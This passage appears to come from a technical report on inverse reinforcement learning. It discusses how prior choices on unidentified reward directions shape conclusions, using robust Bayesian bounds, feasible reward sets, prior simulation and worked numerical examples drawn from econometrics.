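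Baumeister and Hamilton (2020), in *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*, describe the traditional restrictions as a claim to exact prior knowledge, and propose Bayesian inference as a way to admit that this knowledge is imperfect. Researchers can treat the reward of a reference action the same way. In the two-action example, unlimited observations show that r₁ − r₂ = 2. Suppose a researcher believes that action 2 is worth roughly nothing. Fixing r₂ at 0 gives the reward (2, 0) with no uncertainty. A Gaussian prior on r₂ with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 expresses the same belief and also shows how firmly the researcher holds it. Combined with a very wide Gaussian prior on r₁, it gives r₂ = 0 ± 0.5 and r₁ = 2 ± 0.5.

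This approach requires evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as prices, interviews or the measured preferences of similar people, and often nobody has any. If a second researcher believes that r₂ is −2 ± 0.5, further choices by the demonstrator will not bring the two researchers closer to agreement. Giacomini and Kitagawa accept that a justified prior leads to a valid posterior, but they address the case where nobody can justify one. A subjective Bayesian can answer that the alternatives also contain assumptions, and that a stated prior is easier to criticize than a convention. That seems right about anchors and uniform rotations, but it doesn't help the two researchers agree.

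### Allowing every prior on the unidentified part

Giacomini and Kitagawa keep one prior on the identified part and allow every conditional prior on the rest, as long as it gives probability only to values compatible with the identified part. Applying Bayes' rule to each of these priors gives a collection of posteriors, and they report its extremes. The lower probability of a claim is the smallest probability that any posterior in the collection gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. They prove that, for rewards,

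lower probability = P(every equivalent reward satisfies the claim | D),

upper probability = P(at least one equivalent reward satisfies the claim | D).

If even one equivalent reward violates the claim, some prior puts all its weight on that reward. Across priors, the posterior mean of a single number such as r₂ ranges from the expected lower end of the identified set to its expected upper end.

In the two-action example without bounds on the rewards, r₂ can be any number, so the posterior mean can be any number too. If both rewards lie between −3 and 3, the range of posterior means is the identified set found earlier, from −3 to 1. The probability that r₂ is negative has a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1. Under the Gaussian prior with σ = 1, that probability was 92 per cent.

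With limited data, the ends of the range are uncertain too. After 100 choices, the difference was 1.9 ± 0.3, so the posterior mean of r₂ runs from −3 to 1.1 across the allowed priors. A robust 95 per cent credible region must contain at least 95 per cent of the probability under every allowed prior, and here it runs from −3 to about 1.6. This is nearly the same as the cautious frequentist's range in the earlier comparison of credible and confidence sets. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove more generally that, under mild conditions, robust regions have the correct frequentist coverage of the identified set in large samples.

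They also propose a measure of how much a single prior contributes:

1 − (width of the ordinary credible region) / (width of the robust one).

With unlimited data and a bound of 3, this is 0.05 for a uniform prior on r₂ given the difference, about 0.3 for the Gaussian prior with σ = 1, and about 0.8 for the one with σ = 0.3. Without a bound, it is 1 for any proper prior because the robust region is infinitely long.

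The method doesn't take much computation. It draws samples of A from an ordinary posterior and finds the two ends of the identified set for each sample. For a quantity that is linear in the reward, solving a linear program gives each end. When Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of monetary policy, every 90 per cent robust region they reported contained zero. The sign restrictions alone did little to identify the effects, so the part of the prior that data cannot revise had largely determined the ordinary Bayesian results.

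A critic can object that the range includes priors that nobody holds. The lower end, −3, comes from an observer who is certain that r₂ is exactly −3, and a bound chosen for convenience determines both ends. Brown and colleagues' objection that worst-case planning leads to excessive caution also applies if a robot plans for the worst posterior in the collection. Giacomini and Kitagawa suggest reporting the range next to the ordinary single-prior posterior, so that readers can see what the prior added.

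Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, propose a framework between a single prior and complete ambiguity because, they write, both can be poor descriptions of what a researcher knows. One way to do this is to start from a benchmark prior and allow every conditional distribution within a KL divergence κ of it. With the independent Gaussian prior (σ = 1, no bounds) as the benchmark, the mean of r₂ can be anything from −1 − √κ to −1 + √κ. For κ = 0.1, this range is −1.32 to −0.68, which is finite even without a bound on rewards. But the researcher still has to choose κ, and behaviour provides no evidence about it. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, review other ways to construct the set of priors.

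### Reporting the feasible set without a prior

Metelli and colleagues (2021, 2023) avoid choosing a prior by reporting the set of all feasible rewards. This set is the reward optimality region if the demonstrator never errs, and a class of equivalent rewards if the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) applies the feasible-set approach to demonstrators who aren't optimal.

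A user can check whether a conclusion holds for every reward in such a set. In the two-room world, suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the question is whether the demonstrator would rather start in the warm room. Minimizing and maximizing V(warm) − V(cold) over the rewards that fit the behaviour gives a range from −0.58 to 1.53, so some of these rewards imply a preference for the warm room and others for the cold room. The Gaussian prior with σ = 1 gave a 73 per cent probability that the demonstrator prefers the warm room. Tightening the bound doesn't establish a preference either. With a bound below 0.45, no reward fits the behaviour, and at exactly 0.45 the only reward that fits makes the demonstrator indifferent.

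An agent can't act on a set, so it needs a rule for choosing a policy. Minimax regret, which picks the action whose largest possible loss is smallest, needs no prior. In the example with swapped destinations, the margin for going right lay between −0.8 and 1 when a and b were both bounded by 1. Going right can therefore lose at most 0.8 and going left at most 1, so the agent goes right. If the bound on b is 1.2 instead, the margin can fall to −1.16, and the agent goes left. The agent's choice therefore depends on the bounds instead of a prior.

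Defenders of feasible sets can reply that the set is useful even when it doesn't settle a decision. A user with a well-founded prior can apply it later, and a user without one can still rely on whatever holds for every reward in the set. This approach and the robust Bayesian one also differ mainly in how they handle limited data, because Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the set of posterior means converges to the identified set if that set is bounded and convex, as a bounded class of equivalent rewards is.

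### Wide ranges for rewards, narrow ranges for behaviour

Predictions can be precise even when the range of possible rewards is very wide. Norets and Tang (2014), in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*, studied Rust's bus-engine problem, in which a manager decides each period whether to replace an engine, based on which of 90 mileage intervals the engine is in. Earlier work assumed a particular distribution for the private shocks that affect the manager's choices. Norets and Tang allowed any distribution that doesn't depend on mileage. In this report's terms, they relaxed the model of the demonstrator as well as the reward.

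The rewards then became very uncertain. Even with maintenance costs linear in mileage, the identified set included cost parameters five times as large as those that generated the data. Without linearity, it included values that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. But for a change in how quickly buses accumulate mileage, the identified set of predicted replacement probabilities was small at most mileages compared with the sampling error in realistic data. A researcher who only wants these predictions could do without a strong prior on the rewards.

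This result depends on Norets and Tang's normalization, which sets the reward for replacing an engine to zero at every mileage. They prove that normalizing an action's reward this way generally leads to wrong predictions when transitions change, unless the action's true reward is the same in every state. The normalization is justified in their model because a new engine costs the same whatever the mileage of the old one. It would generally lead to wrong predictions for an action such as "brake" in a driving task, whose reward probably depends on the car's speed.

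### Simulating the prior before seeing data

Norets and Tang also show that a prior that looks neutral can strongly favour certain values. Suppose each of the 90 replacement probabilities has a uniform prior, restricted so that the probability rises with mileage. The probability at the highest mileage is then the largest of 90 uniform draws, so its mean is 0.99 and it has only a 1 per cent chance of being below 0.95. They report that a uniform prior truncated to their model's restrictions can dominate the likelihood even in samples of moderate size. They instead use a hierarchical prior, in which the probabilities share parameters that are themselves uncertain, so that they can all be low or all be high.

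Drawing a few hundred policies from the prior would reveal this problem before any data arrive. The same check works for the scale of a reward prior. This table uses one state and two actions, with γ = 0, β = 1 and independent Gaussian rewards.

| Prior standard deviation of each reward | Demonstrator picks the better action less than 55% of the time | Demonstrator picks it more than 99% of the time |
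|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% | 75% |

A researcher might choose σ = 10 in order to be vague, but it amounts to a strong belief that demonstrators rarely make mistakes.

Simulating policies in the demonstrator's own environment tests only p(A), because two priors with the same p(A) generate the same policies. To examine p(V | A), we have to simulate answers to questions that the demonstrations don't cover but that someone knows something about, such as whether the demonstrator would press a button that ends the task, or what it would do if two destinations were swapped. For the two-room demonstrator, the Gaussian prior with σ = 1 gives a 27 per cent probability that it would rather start in the cold room. A researcher who finds that absurd knows something that the prior should include.

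### Changing the prior and watching the decisions

After inference, Norets and Tang recommend comparing the posterior with both the prior and the identified set, to separate the effects of limited data, lack of identification and the shape of the prior. For rewards, the comparison should be along the unidentified directions. In the two-action example, the average of the two rewards is one such direction, and its posterior stayed the same as its prior.

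We can try other priors on V without running the inference again. For each posterior sample of the reward, we calculate the advantages, discard V and draw a new V from another conditional prior. Because the posterior factorizes, the result is an exact sample from the posterior under the new prior, provided that p(A) stays the same and the original samples were accurate.

The next step is to vary the prior's scale, offset and family, and record which decisions change. Suppose the agent in the two-action example can also decline both actions and receive 0. The observer knows that r₁ − r₂ = 2, so action 1 is better than action 2 under every prior. The table shows whether the agent should take action 1 or decline.

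| Prior on each reward | Mean of r₁ | Expected-reward agent | CVaR of r₁, worst 5% | Risk-averse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | takes it | 0.27 | takes it |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.0 | takes it | −0.46 | declines |
| Gaussian, σ = 1, prior means −2 | −1.0 | declines | −2.46 | declines |
| Uniform on [−3, 3] | 1.0 | takes it | −0.90 | declines |
| Beta on [0, 3] | 2.5 | takes it | 2.00 | takes it |

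A report on this demonstrator can state without qualification that action 1 is better than action 2. It should add that whether to act at all depends on the offset for an expected-reward agent, and on both the offset and the scale for a risk-averse one. This is more informative than a posterior mean and standard deviation for r₁, and it also shows what further evidence to collect. Here, it would help to know whether the demonstrator would ever decline to act. In other problems, demonstrations under different dynamics may help, as Villin and colleagues propose.

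Testing a handful of alternative priors can miss one that would reverse a decision. The robust range accounts for all the alternatives, but it can be so wide that it settles hardly any decisions. It therefore makes sense to calculate the range first and argue about particular priors only for the decisions it does not settle.

### Why learning the scale from the same behaviour doesn't help

Researchers who learn the prior's parameters from the demonstrations must still choose the family of priors. In empirical Bayes, they pick the parameters that fit the demonstrations best, and in hierarchical Bayes they put a further prior on the parameters. If the unknown parameter is the scale σ, the demonstrations provide evidence about it only through how probable each value makes the observed advantages, as with the kernel weights that Levine and colleagues learn. Learning σ changes p(V | A) only because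 the chosen family uses σ to set both the size of the advantages and the spread of V.

For example, suppose an observer sees unlimited choices in each of 1,000 separate two-action problems, and the reward differences r₁ − r₂ have a standard deviation of 1.41 across problems. If the observer assumes that all rewards are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, they will infer that σ is about 1 and that the average of the two rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.71 across problems. But suppose the two rewards in each problem also share a common amount with standard deviation τ. This amount cancels out of the differences, so every value of τ fits the data equally well. The standard deviation of the average becomes √(0.5 + τ²), which is 3.08 for τ = 3. The estimate of 0.71 assumes that τ is 0, and adding more problems of this kind cannot test that assumption.

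Averaging a hierarchical prior over its unknown parameters gives a single prior on rewards. The data don't update that prior's conditional p(V | A), and Giacomini and Kitagawa's formula for the posterior applies unchanged.

Learning a prior from several demonstrators has the same limit when they all leave the same directions unidentified. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of the states are nonnegative and add up to 1, and learn its parameters across tasks. They say this has the advantage of clearly separating the reward from β. But in the two-room world, rewards of (0, 1) with β = 2 produce the same behaviour as rewards of (0.25, 0.75) with β = 4, so we can't tell from any number of such demonstrators which pair describes the population. Adding a known reward to the tasks, as Amin and colleagues do, could distinguish the two.
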